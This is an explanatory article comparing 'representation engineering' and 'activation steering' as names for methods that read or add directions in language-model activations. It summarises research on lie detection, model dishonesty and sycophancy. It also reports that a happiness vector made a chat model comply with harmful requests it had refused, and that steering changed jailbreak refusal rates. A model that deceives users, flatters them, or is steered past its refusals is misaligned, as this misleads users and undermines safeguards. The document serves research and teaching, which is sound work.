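# Representation engineering and activation steering as rival names for one family of methods

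## Reading and adding directions inside a language model

Representation engineering and activation steering are names for a family of methods that read or change the internal numbers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model computes long lists of these numbers as it processes text. Researchers have found that patterns in the numbers track properties of the text, such as whether it is in French or whether a statement is true, and that changing the numbers in the right way changes what the model writes. Researchers use several names for this work and disagree about which practices each name covers. To follow the disagreement, readers need to understand two operations, each of which can be written as one line of arithmetic.

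### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which transform them in turn. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given input. The model computes new activations for every input, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

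Most large language models are transformers, whose layers pass information to one another through a running total at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes its output from weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, then adds that output to the stream. The stream may be anywhere from a few hundred numbers long in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

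Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. This is a large part of why outside edits work. If a researcher adds a vector at a middle layer, the later layers receive it just as they receive the output of any earlier layer.

### Concepts as directions

An activation made of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and one made of 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, where the geometry works the same way. A direction in that space is a vector that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. The further an activation lies along it, the more of the concept the input should contain. In the classic example, which uses vectors for single words, subtracting "king" from "queen" gives a vector close to "woman" minus "man", which suggests a direction for gender.

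The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it, and Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis.

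Whether researchers find a direction can also depend on how they define the concept. One example in the survey is a small model trained on move records from the board game Othello. A linear classifier using only the model's activations distinguished white pieces from black ones with 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the task was to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

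People can still use directions in practice. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that the structure only needs to be approximately linear where one intervenes.

To find a direction, researchers often start with a contrast pair, meaning two inputs that differ mainly in the concept of interest. They run both through the model, record the activations at the same layer, and subtract one from the other. What the inputs have in common should roughly cancel, leaving the concept. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used the prompts "Love" and "Hate" as a contrast pair in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The difference from a single pair also reflects incidental details of its wording. Averaging over many pairs reduces their influence, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation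 Addition*.

### The two operations

Reading takes the dot product of an activation h with a direction v:

score = v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

Here d is the length of the two lists. The result is a single number, the score. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the underlying expectation as a testable claim that the score should rise steadily as the property becomes more present in the input.

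Adding replaces the activation with a shifted one and lets the model carry on from there:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative α pushes away from it. A steering vector is a vector added to activations in this way while the model is running.

A toy model whose activations have only two numbers illustrates both operations. Suppose the model is asked the same question twice, and its activation is (4, 5) when instructed to answer honestly and (1, 1) when instructed to lie. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

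Reading scores an activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The honest activation scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the dishonest one scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The midpoint, 3.9, is a reasonable cut-off for a crude lie detector. A new input with h = (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which falls on the dishonest side.

Adding αv with α = 3 moves the activation to (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). A second reading gives 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5.0, which is on the honest side. The score rose by exactly 3 because v has length 1, so v·(h + αv) = v·h + α. With α = −3, the score would have dropped to −1.0.

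That rise follows from arithmetic and would happen for any v of length 1, including one picked at random. Whether the model now writes more honest answers depends on what the later layers do with the shifted activation, so it has to be tested separately and can't be inferred from a good detector score.

The strength α has no natural unit either. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how widely activations spread within a group of similar texts. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in a Gemma model, so a push large enough to overwhelm the Llama model's activations would barely change the Gemma model's. They therefore scale the push to the activation's length, ‖h‖, by adding α‖h‖v.

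### Both operations on real models

Researchers were reading directions before they began adding them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced what is now called a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. With two classes, the probe takes the dot product of the activations with a learned direction v, adds a constant, and applies a cut-off. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers because measuring with them did not affect the network.

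Probes are now used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version computes the dot product at every token and averages the results. It did poorly on very long inputs, so the team moved to more elaborate designs, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on its customer-facing Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed, which adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas having a second language model check every request can double that cost.

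Other projects use the same vector for both reading and adding. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean over all roles from the average for the model answering as its ordinary assistant self. The resulting direction should measure how much a model is behaving as an assistant.

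Lu and colleagues first used the direction for reading. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress. The score fell as the conversation went on, and the model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. When they used the direction for adding, a mild push away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and a stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style of speech. To counter the drift, they read the score continually and corrected the activation only when the score left its normal range, which made harmful responses rarer without hurting the models' abilities. Because this procedure both reads and adds, it is hard to classify as one or the other.

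### Whether one direction serves for both

The toy example used the same v for reading and adding. This is convenient and common, but the best v for reading may not be the best for adding.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose (4, 5) and (1, 1) are now the averages of many honest and many dishonest activations, and that within each group the first number has variance 1 while the second, for unrelated reasons, has variance 16. A good detector should rely mostly on the first number. Fisher's discriminant, the standard method, does this by dividing each part of the difference by its variance when, as here, the two numbers vary independently. This gives (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). The two groups are 3.2 standard deviations apart along that direction, against 1.5 along the plain difference, (3, 4). But the new direction is less suited to steering. Adding (3, 0.25) to the dishonest average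 gives (4, 1.25), well short of the honest average at (4, 5), while adding the plain difference gives exactly (4, 5).

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on three models from different families, using truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They built a series of directions ranging from the variance-adjusted direction to the plain difference, then compared how strongly each one steered the model when all were scaled to disturb its predictions on unrelated sentences equally. In every model and for both concepts, the direction that steered best was closer to the plain difference than the one that read best. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best range of directions for steering was at least as close to the plain difference as the best range for reading in 59 of 60 cases. They calculated their reading directions from a formula, so a probe trained in the usual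 way could behave somewhat differently.

There is a theoretical case for treating reading and adding as two uses of the same direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish "measurement", where a linear probe predicts a concept, from "intervention", where adding a vector changes that concept and leaves others alone. They prove that the two vectors for a concept coincide under a modified dot product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently (such as the language of a text and the gender of the person it describes) are at right angles. Under the ordinary dot product, the two vectors can differ. Lee and colleagues add that the proof covers only the model's last layer, while Turner and colleagues found steering most effective in the middle layers.

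### How this differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want to change a model's behavior use prompting, which means writing it an instruction. Developers may also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples. Ostermann and colleagues sort the options by what they alter: prompting alters the input, fine-tuning the weights, and steering the activations. Fine-tuning is hard to undo, whereas steering stops as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. Reading a direction isn't one of these options because it doesn't change the model's input, weights, or activations.

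Prompting also works by changing activations, so it is not sharply separate from steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat prompting as a form of steering and compare it with popular steering methods. A prompt shifts activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern, and the models they trained to imitate it outperform existing steering methods.

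Prompting also outperforms steering in most comparisons. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting did better overall, although steering could match or beat it on the most coarsely defined behaviours. Steering also saves little memory. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) puts the extra memory for a steering vector at about 0.02% for a typical mid-sized model with a context of some 4,000 tokens, against roughly 2.5% for a 100-token prompt. The prompt's share shrinks as conversations get longer.

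### Two names

The names date from 2023. In a forum post that May, a group of researchers coined "activation engineering" for adding directions, which many people now call activation steering. That October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used its title as the name for reading and adding together. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether reading and adding are separate techniques. Because both use a vector, some readers may see a single technique with two uses and find a second name redundant. Readers who care more about purpose distinguish measuring a model from controlling it, and may want one name for the pair and another for control alone.

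## The case for representation engineering as the wider field

Zou and colleagues proposed the name representation engineering (RepE) for a way of studying neural networks that includes steering as only one part. The basic things it studies are representations, which are patterns of activity across many of a network's units. They call this "top-down transparency" and divide it into representation reading, which locates and measures a concept, and representation control, which changes it.

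"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" presents its approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network in terms of individual neurons and the circuits that connect them. The paper cites activation engineering among earlier work but hardly treats it as a competitor.

### The argument from neuroscience

Zou and colleagues took the contrast between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains thought by tracing connections between neurons, as Charles Sherrington did for reflexes. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains thought through the joint activity of populations of neurons.

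Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian accounts differ in how they explain experiments in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the Sherringtonian account, the signal passes from neurons that respond to motion to neurons that add up the evidence. In the Hopfieldian account, the activity of many neurons is a single point in a space, where one axis tracks the strength of the motion and another tracks the monkey's choice. This space is similar to the activation space in which AI researchers look for directions.

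The case for working top-down is partly practical, since finding circuits takes a lot of manual work. Psychologists also don't study people one neurotransmitter at a time, even if psychology could in principle be derived that way, and Zou and colleagues think neural networks, as complex systems, should likewise be studied at a higher level. They add that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. That conclusion seems too strong, because a network with spare circuits could also keep working without a layer.

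Neuroscientists had not settled the matter either. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) organised a conference session on bringing the two views together, described in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. Zou and colleagues want research using both approaches and accept that they can overlap, but insist that RepE is "not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry".

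This argument distinguishes RepE from circuit research but not from activation engineering, which also works with whole activations rather than individual neurons.

### Reading with linear artificial tomography

The paper's baseline method for reading is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues compare to a brain scan. It has three steps.

1. **Stimulus and task.** Researchers choose texts for the model to process and wrap each one in a prompt. For a concept such as truthfulness, the prompt asks the model to consider how much truthfulness an answer contains and breaks off just before the model would state the amount. For a "function", meaning something the model does, they use two prompts with opposite instructions. To study honesty, they had the model pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a dishonest person in the other.
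2. **Collecting activity.** They record the model's activations. For a concept they normally use the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For a function they use every token of the response, since the model has to keep being honest or dishonest as it writes.
3. **Linear model.** They pair up the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. That axis is the "reading vector", and new inputs get their scores from a dot product with it. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

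PCA lets LAT work with unlabelled pairs. If nobody has recorded which text in each pair is the honest one, half the differences might come out as (3, 4) and half as (−3, −4). Their average is (0, 0), which gives no direction, but PCA ignores the signs and recovers the axis (0.6, 0.8). If all the differences were (3, 4), standard PCA would fail because it begins by subtracting the average. This is probably why Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference when they study functions.

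They describe the procedure as unsupervised. PCA does find the axis without labels, but it can't determine which end is the honest one, so they use labels to set the sign. They also use labels to choose the best layer. The method can go wrong when there are few examples. In a small fraction of runs, the main axis of variation was a superficial feature of the texts, and accuracy fell well below the average.

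### Three ways to control a model

The simplest control method reuses the reading vector by adding it to the model's activations. According to Zou and colleagues, its weakness is that it pushes them in the same direction whatever the input.

A contrast vector adapts to the input. The researchers add opposed instructions to each input, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and use the difference between the resulting representations as the vector. Because a change at one layer affects all the later ones, they edit the chosen layers in order, starting with the earliest, and compute a new contrast vector for each. This takes more than three times the usual computation each time the model runs.

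Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) avoids that running cost by training the change into the model. The researchers attach adapters, which are small matrices of new weights, and leave the original weights alone. At each target layer they set a goal for the activation:

target = h + αc + βv

Here h is the original model's activation, c is the contrast vector, v is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the strengths. Training adjusts the adapters to reduce the distance between the adapted model's activations and the target, on the response tokens only. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0 and trained for just 40 to 80 steps. They can then merge the adapters into the weights and run the model at normal speed, with no vector added. LoRRA is therefore a form of fine-tuning, but its training target is an activation instead of text.

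For methods that use vectors, the paper also gives three ways to combine the vector with the activation. This table shows how each affects an activation's score when v has length 1.

| Operation | New activation | Score of 2 becomes | Score of −2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination (adding) | h + v | 3 | −1 |
| Piecewise | h + sign(v·h)v | 3 | −3 |
| Projection | h − (v·h)v | 0 | 0 |

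Adding the direction moves every score the same way. The piecewise operation pushes each activation further towards the side it is already on, and projection removes the direction from the activation.

### Results on honesty

The best-known result concerns TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used a version in which the model's answer is the listed option to which it assigns the highest probability. They tested two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat and included a variant of Turner and colleagues' activation addition (ActAdd).

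| Method | 7B model, % correct | 13B model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points (from 35.9% to 54.0%) came from the contrast vector, the method that needs the most compute, on the larger model. The reading vector, the new method closest to ordinary steering, gained 6.5 points on that model and 3.1 on the smaller one.

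Zou and colleagues tested reading on the same questions by ignoring the model's own choice and picking the answer with the highest LAT score. Accuracy on a 70B model rose from 29.9% to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the stimuli. They concluded that models often know the truth but give a different answer, which they call dishonesty.

Another of their baselines weakens that conclusion. They asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale, and accuracy rose to 59.2% on the 70B model. On the 13B model, asking gave 50.3%, while LAT gave between 49.6% and 54.2%. Asking the question in a different form therefore closes much of the gap, without any use of the model's activations. Some of the apparent dishonesty is probably an effect of scoring answers by their probability.

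TruthfulQA also can't distinguish a model that lies from one that is mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) measures honesty more directly, by checking whether models under pressure contradict their own stated beliefs. LoRRA made models more honest on this test but did not completely stop them lying. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three vector methods raised the share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% for a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B. The gains were smaller on kinds of question less similar to those used to develop the vectors.

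LAT can also serve as a lie detector. The honesty vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples, and Zou and colleagues built a detector by summing scores over 20 middle layers. It detected lies and hallucinations in new formats, but it also reacted when a model discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless text, so these scores may reflect the topic of a text as much as any intention behind it.

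### Memorised quotations and other tests

The memorisation experiment has the most convincing controls. Zou and colleagues extracted one vector by contrasting famous quotations with invented ones, and another by doing the same with the openings of literary works. They gave a 13B LLaMA-2 model more than 100 famous quotations to complete. Without intervention, it recited 89.3% of them exactly. Subtracting the quotation vector reduced this to 47.6%, and subtracting the literature vector to 37.9%.

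Shuffling the components of the vectors, which keeps their length but destroys their direction, left the rate at 85–87%. The fall therefore depended on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the model. The model also didn't lose its general knowledge, since its accuracy on the dates of historical events slipped only from 97.2% to 96.2%. Oddly, the vector from literary openings worked better on quotations than the vector from quotations did, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

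Other tests covered a wide range of behaviour. Adding a happiness vector made a chat model comply with every harmful request in the test, all of which it had previously refused. Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to make models less power-seeking and less immoral in text adventure games. Averaged over 30 games, the 13B model's power score fell modestly, from 105.4 to 99.9, and its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, with no loss of in-game reward.

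### Why put reading and control under one name

One reason to study reading and control together is that each can inform the other. Zou and colleagues examined a jailbreak, a string of text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They found that a LAT vector still separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy when the jailbreak was present. The model had not mistaken the harmful requests for safe ones, so they tried strengthening the existing signal with the piecewise operation. Refusals of harmful requests under an automated jailbreak rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests the model followed fell from 98% to 92%. Plain addition did nearly as well, at 81% and 92%, so the result owes more to the reading that motivated it than to the piecewise operation.

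Controlling a model can also test whether it uses a direction found by reading its activations. Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for "utility", or how good a situation is for the person in it. They checked whether each direction identified the better of two scenarios, whether adding or subtracting it changed the tone of the model's writing, and whether removing it lowered accuracy. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, identified the better scenario most often but had little or no effect on the writing. Subtracting the average activation for bad scenarios from the average for good ones did best overall. Testing only for reading would have favored a direction that the model apparently makes little use of.

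This is a good argument for doing both kinds of experiment. It is a weaker argument for a single name, because it also means that the best method for one kind can fail at the other, as Sadeghi and Becker later found when they compared reading and steering directions.

The other reason for using the wider name is that it covers LoRRA. "Activation steering" describes LoRRA poorly because the method changes weights, and the finished model runs without any added vector. Ostermann and colleagues, who classify methods by what they alter, could reasonably classify it as fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues instead emphasize that the researchers chose an internal representation as the thing to change. The wider name is useful to readers who classify methods by their target, but it groups together methods that others would separate because they change different parts of the model.

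### What "identify and characterize" claims

In their abstract, Zou and colleagues write that they "identify and characterize the emerging area of representation engineering". They call the area "emerging", which implies that others were already working in it. They are claiming to have recognised that scattered work belongs together and to have defined the field's limits, not to have invented it. This fits how they present their methods, as improvements on earlier work that edited activations.

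They go further in the introduction, writing that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people were already working in the area. The two statements are compatible if the techniques existed and only the philosophy connecting them was new, which is probably the most defensible version of the claim.

The publicity was less careful. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #23* that the paper "introduces a new approach" to understanding and controlling AI. Zou and colleagues also called the approach new in a summary for a general audience on the organisation's website. Readers who first saw the name there could easily have concluded that the techniques themselves dated from October 2023.

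### How the case has changed

The argument from scope became stronger when *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) adapted LoRRA to stop models from producing harmful text. Training pushed the model's activations on harmful responses away from their original direction until they were at right angles to it, and kept the activations on ordinary conversations as close as possible to the originals.

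On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten conditions, nine of them attacks. The model's score on a standard test of conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The method relies on a training objective defined on activations, with no contrast pair or steering vector, so it fits easily under representation engineering but is hard to call steering in the usual sense. The same paper's review of earlier research also lists work on steering under the heading "Representation Engineering", along with work on finding structure in representations and editing knowledge.

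Zou (2024) gave a broader definition in a talk that October, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*: "By representations, we mean both model weights and activations." Engineering, Zou added, means "reading, probing, and control". Steering vectors then cover much of what researchers do when they intervene, but the field also includes fine-tuning towards a target inside the model. The 2023 paper had already mentioned weights as something control could act on. But if weights are representations by definition, then all fine-tuning controls representations, because all fine-tuning changes weights. The name usefully separates representation engineering from fine-tuning in general only if it is limited to fine-tuning with an internal target, as in LoRRA and the circuit-breaker method.

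Zou was asked how RepE compares with fine-tuning and said that RepE needs no labelled data. This is true of much of LAT but not of circuit breakers, which depend on a carefully assembled set of harmful responses.

Dan Hendrycks co-authored the 2023 RepE paper, which called for research from both directions, but he later became more critical of mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) called the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent" and argued for putting fewer resources into the mechanistic kind. They still described RepE as a "promising emerging field", citing its progress in making models forget dangerous knowledge, behave more honestly, resist attacks and hold different values. All four are examples of control, although the 2023 paper had presented RepE mainly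 as a route to transparency.

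## The case for activation engineering and steering as the earlier and plainer name

The researchers who coined "activation engineering" focused entirely on controlling models. Alex Turner led the group, which worked in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for people starting out in AI alignment. They posted their early results on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, and used several names for their method within a few months.

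### From cheese vectors to activation engineering

LessWrong's *Activation Engineering*, a page that collects the forum's posts on the subject, gives the dates of the posts in which each name appeared.

| Date in 2023 | New names |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Cheese vector, algebraic value-editing conjecture |
| 31 March | Top-right vector, motivational vector, X-vector |
| 13 May | Activation engineering, activation addition |
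| 28 July | Activation steering |
| 6 September | ActAdd |

The first experiments used a small maze-solving network rather than a language model. Other researchers had trained it to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese, which they always placed near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner's group ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, recorded the activations about halfway through the network, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they subtracted the result, which they called the "cheese vector", from the activations in later runs, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

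Turner then made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with an open path to the top-right corner to the same maze without one. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, often in other mazes too, and Turner could combine it with the cheese vector. He couldn't explain why each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't keep it away from the corner.

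"Algebraic value editing" came about two months before "activation engineering". It referred both to a technique and to Turner's conjecture that researchers could deeply change how a model behaves without retraining it, for example by computing a "niceness vector" from nice and not-nice prompts and adding it to the model's activations. Turner first put the chance that this would work in language models at 60%, then lowered it to 35% on 4 March and raised it to 65% on 9 March.

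The terms "value editing" and "motivational vector" both reflect Turner's hope that he was changing the network's goals. They fit shard theory, the group's preferred account of trained agents, in which an agent has many separate motivations and its situation determines which ones are active. The post of 13 May still discussed goals and shard theory, but the term it introduced referred to neither. "We coin the phrase 'activation engineering'", the group wrote, and they applied it to any technique that steers a model by modifying its activations. Their examples included activation addition and switching off an attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens.

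### Activation addition step by step

Turner and colleagues wrote the method up as a paper and shortened its name to ActAdd. It has five steps.

1. Choose two prompts, one for the desired property and one for its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run each prompt through the model as far as a chosen layer, and record the activation at every token position.
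3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position. This gives a short list of vectors, one for each token.
4. Multiply them all by a coefficient c, usually between 3 and 15 in absolute value.
5. Run the user's prompt to the same layer, add the vectors at its first few positions, and let the model carry on from there.

At each position i that the vectors cover, the activation changes as follows:

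h_i becomes h_i + c(h⁺_i − h⁻_i)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ come from the two steering prompts. The subscripts matter because ActAdd adds a different vector at each position, whereas many later methods add the same vector at every position.

As a simplified example, suppose each activation is a single number. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in the experiments, splits "Hate" into two tokens, so "Love" needs one space of padding. Both prompts also begin with a standard start marker. If the activations are (7, 4, 1) for "Love" and (7, 1, 2) for "Hate", the difference is (0, 3, −1), and multiplying by a coefficient of 5 gives (0, 15, −5). The first number is always zero because the model processes text from left to right, so the words after the marker can't affect its activation. If the user's prompt is "I hate you because", with activations (7, 2, 6, 3, 4), the steered activations are (7, 17, 1, 3, 4). Only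 "I" and "hate" change directly. The words after them change in later layers, as the model combines information from earlier words.

With this vector, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The group had picked this completion out of 30.

The second prompt is needed because adding "Love" alone worked less well. It can mention the same topic as the first. Subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly" produced a vector that made the model talk about weddings.

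Turner and colleagues say ActAdd needs no optimisation because they compute the vector directly instead of training it. They still tried a grid of values to find the best layer and coefficient, and somebody has to think of a good pair of prompts. In one case, they spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and didn't find one.

### What activation addition achieved

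The wedding experiments produced the clearest result. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and steered it with a vector made by subtracting the activations for a space from those for "weddings". They added the vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, generated 200 completions of 40 tokens for each layer, and counted how many contained any of nine words such as "bride" or "married". At the best layer, the sixth, over 90% did, compared with about 2% without steering.

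The effect is large, but the test was easy. It used a single prompt that leaves plenty of room for wedding talk, and counting keywords doesn't show whether the text makes sense. The paper's other tests address some of these weaknesses. On 300,000 web documents, half of which mentioned weddings, the vector made the model better at predicting the wedding-related text and had little effect on the rest. It also made almost no difference to the model's answers on nearly 30,000 general-knowledge questions.

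A later version of the paper also tested whether steering could reduce toxic language. The average toxicity score of OPT, a Meta model, fell by about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112, but its text became less fluent, and its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. For the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering a model towards a topic was evidently much easier than making it less toxic.

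### Activation steering and averaging over many pairs

The first title on LessWrong's list to use the phrase "activation steering" is dated 28 July 2023. Nina Rimsky, whom the site now lists as Nina Panickssery, wrote the post in the SERI MATS programme, with Evan Hubinger as mentor. Rimsky published a follow-up on 9 August and thanked Turner for feedback and ideas. A commenter on the follow-up praised its "simple activation engineering methodology", so at least one reader was already using the two names interchangeably.

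In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Rimsky studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Rimsky took questions in which the user states an opinion and paired each with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer. Rimsky ran 5,000 of these pairs through the 7B base version of Llama 2, recorded the activation at the last token of each answer, and averaged the differences between the two answers' activations. Subtracting the resulting vector raised the model's score on TruthfulQA and adding it lowered the score, even though the vector came from questions of opinion and TruthfulQA consists of questions about facts.

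If the incidental differences between pairs are independent, averaging shrinks them by the square root of the number of pairs, so 5,000 pairs reduce them about 70-fold. But averaging can't remove anything that differs in the same way in every pair. A sycophantic answer also agrees with the user, so a sycophancy vector may partly be an agreement vector. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, the August post, Rimsky reported that subtracting the sycophancy vector sometimes made the model more disagreeable and led to factual errors.

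Rimsky, Turner, Hubinger and others developed this into contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each contrast pair is now a multiple-choice question with both answers, and the two texts are identical except for the final letter:

v = average over pairs of (h with the answer showing the behaviour − h with the other answer)

The researchers record the activation h at the answer letter. They then represent the behaviour with a single vector, which they add at every position, usually with a coefficient of +1 or −1.

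Alex Turner's post on CAA compares the method with fine-tuning on the same data. For the fine-tuned versions, the team trained only layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, the same layer where they added the vector. They then asked the models open-ended questions and had Claude 2 judge how many answers were sycophantic.

| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
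| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector raised sycophancy by 14 percentage points, while fine-tuning towards sycophancy raised it by 4.5. Together they raised it by 24.5 points, more than the sum, which suggests they don't simply make the same change. Turner warned against generalising from this one case.

The comparison is much less informative for reducing sycophancy, which is what developers would want. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy to 1% and fine-tuning reduced it to 2%, and both figures are too close to zero to show which works better. Subtracting the vector also lowered the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63% to 58%.

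CAA has since become the standard way to reduce sycophancy, according to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026). That paper steered two models towards personas marked by doubt or scrutiny, using vectors originally made for role-playing. This also reduced sycophancy and, unlike CAA, kept the models accurate when the user was right. The result fits Rimsky's early observation that a model can become less sycophantic partly by becoming more contrary.

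In the CAA post, Turner also expected activation addition to work just as well on the most advanced models. A later note under that passage reads "I was wrong!"

### The argument for the name

Part of the case is that the "activation" names came first. "Representation engineering" appeared in October 2023, five months after "activation engineering" and about two months after "activation steering", and Turner later called the RepE paper "follow-on" work. These dates establish only which name came first, not who first used the technique, and Turner and colleagues themselves credit two earlier papers with pioneering activation engineering.

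A better argument is that people can tell from the name what researchers change. Turner and colleagues classify methods of controlling a language model by what each method changes, as Ostermann and colleagues later did. Anyone who knows what prompt engineering is can guess what activation engineering is. LessWrong's definition also compares activation engineering with fine-tuning and writing prompts.

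For this to be a useful category, adding a vector has to do something that a prompt doesn't. The May post tested this by comparing a "weddings" vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of the text. Both made sentences about weddings easier for GPT-2-XL to predict, by similar amounts. But the extra word also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) by 13% on unrelated sentences about shipping, while the vector left it almost unchanged, so the two aren't equivalent. As the group pointed out, nobody would write such a crude prompt in practice, so the test doesn't show that steering is better than prompting.

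The name also assumes very little about how models think. "Activation" refers only to numbers that the model computes, whereas "representation" implies that those numbers stand for something, and Zou and colleagues defended their choice of that word with a view taken from neuroscience. Even if models had no single direction for honesty, people could still add vectors to activations and see what happened. Assuming little matters because the names of individual vectors imply more than anyone has shown. Turner cautions that a "corrigibility vector", named after an AI's willingness to accept correction, won't necessarily make a model corrigible in the sense researchers intended.

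The term "activation engineering" is free of theory, which makes it more useful to people who don't share the researchers' views. The researchers were less neutral than the term, since they had started with "value editing" and took their results as evidence that models represent features as directions.

The name "activation steering" is not always strictly literal. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the same vector at every position, so developers could build the vector into the model as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. The steered model then takes no extra compute to run. But a bias is one of the model's weights, so this version of CAA edits the weights. Calling it activation steering is still reasonable, because the edit has exactly the same effect as adding the vector to the activations.

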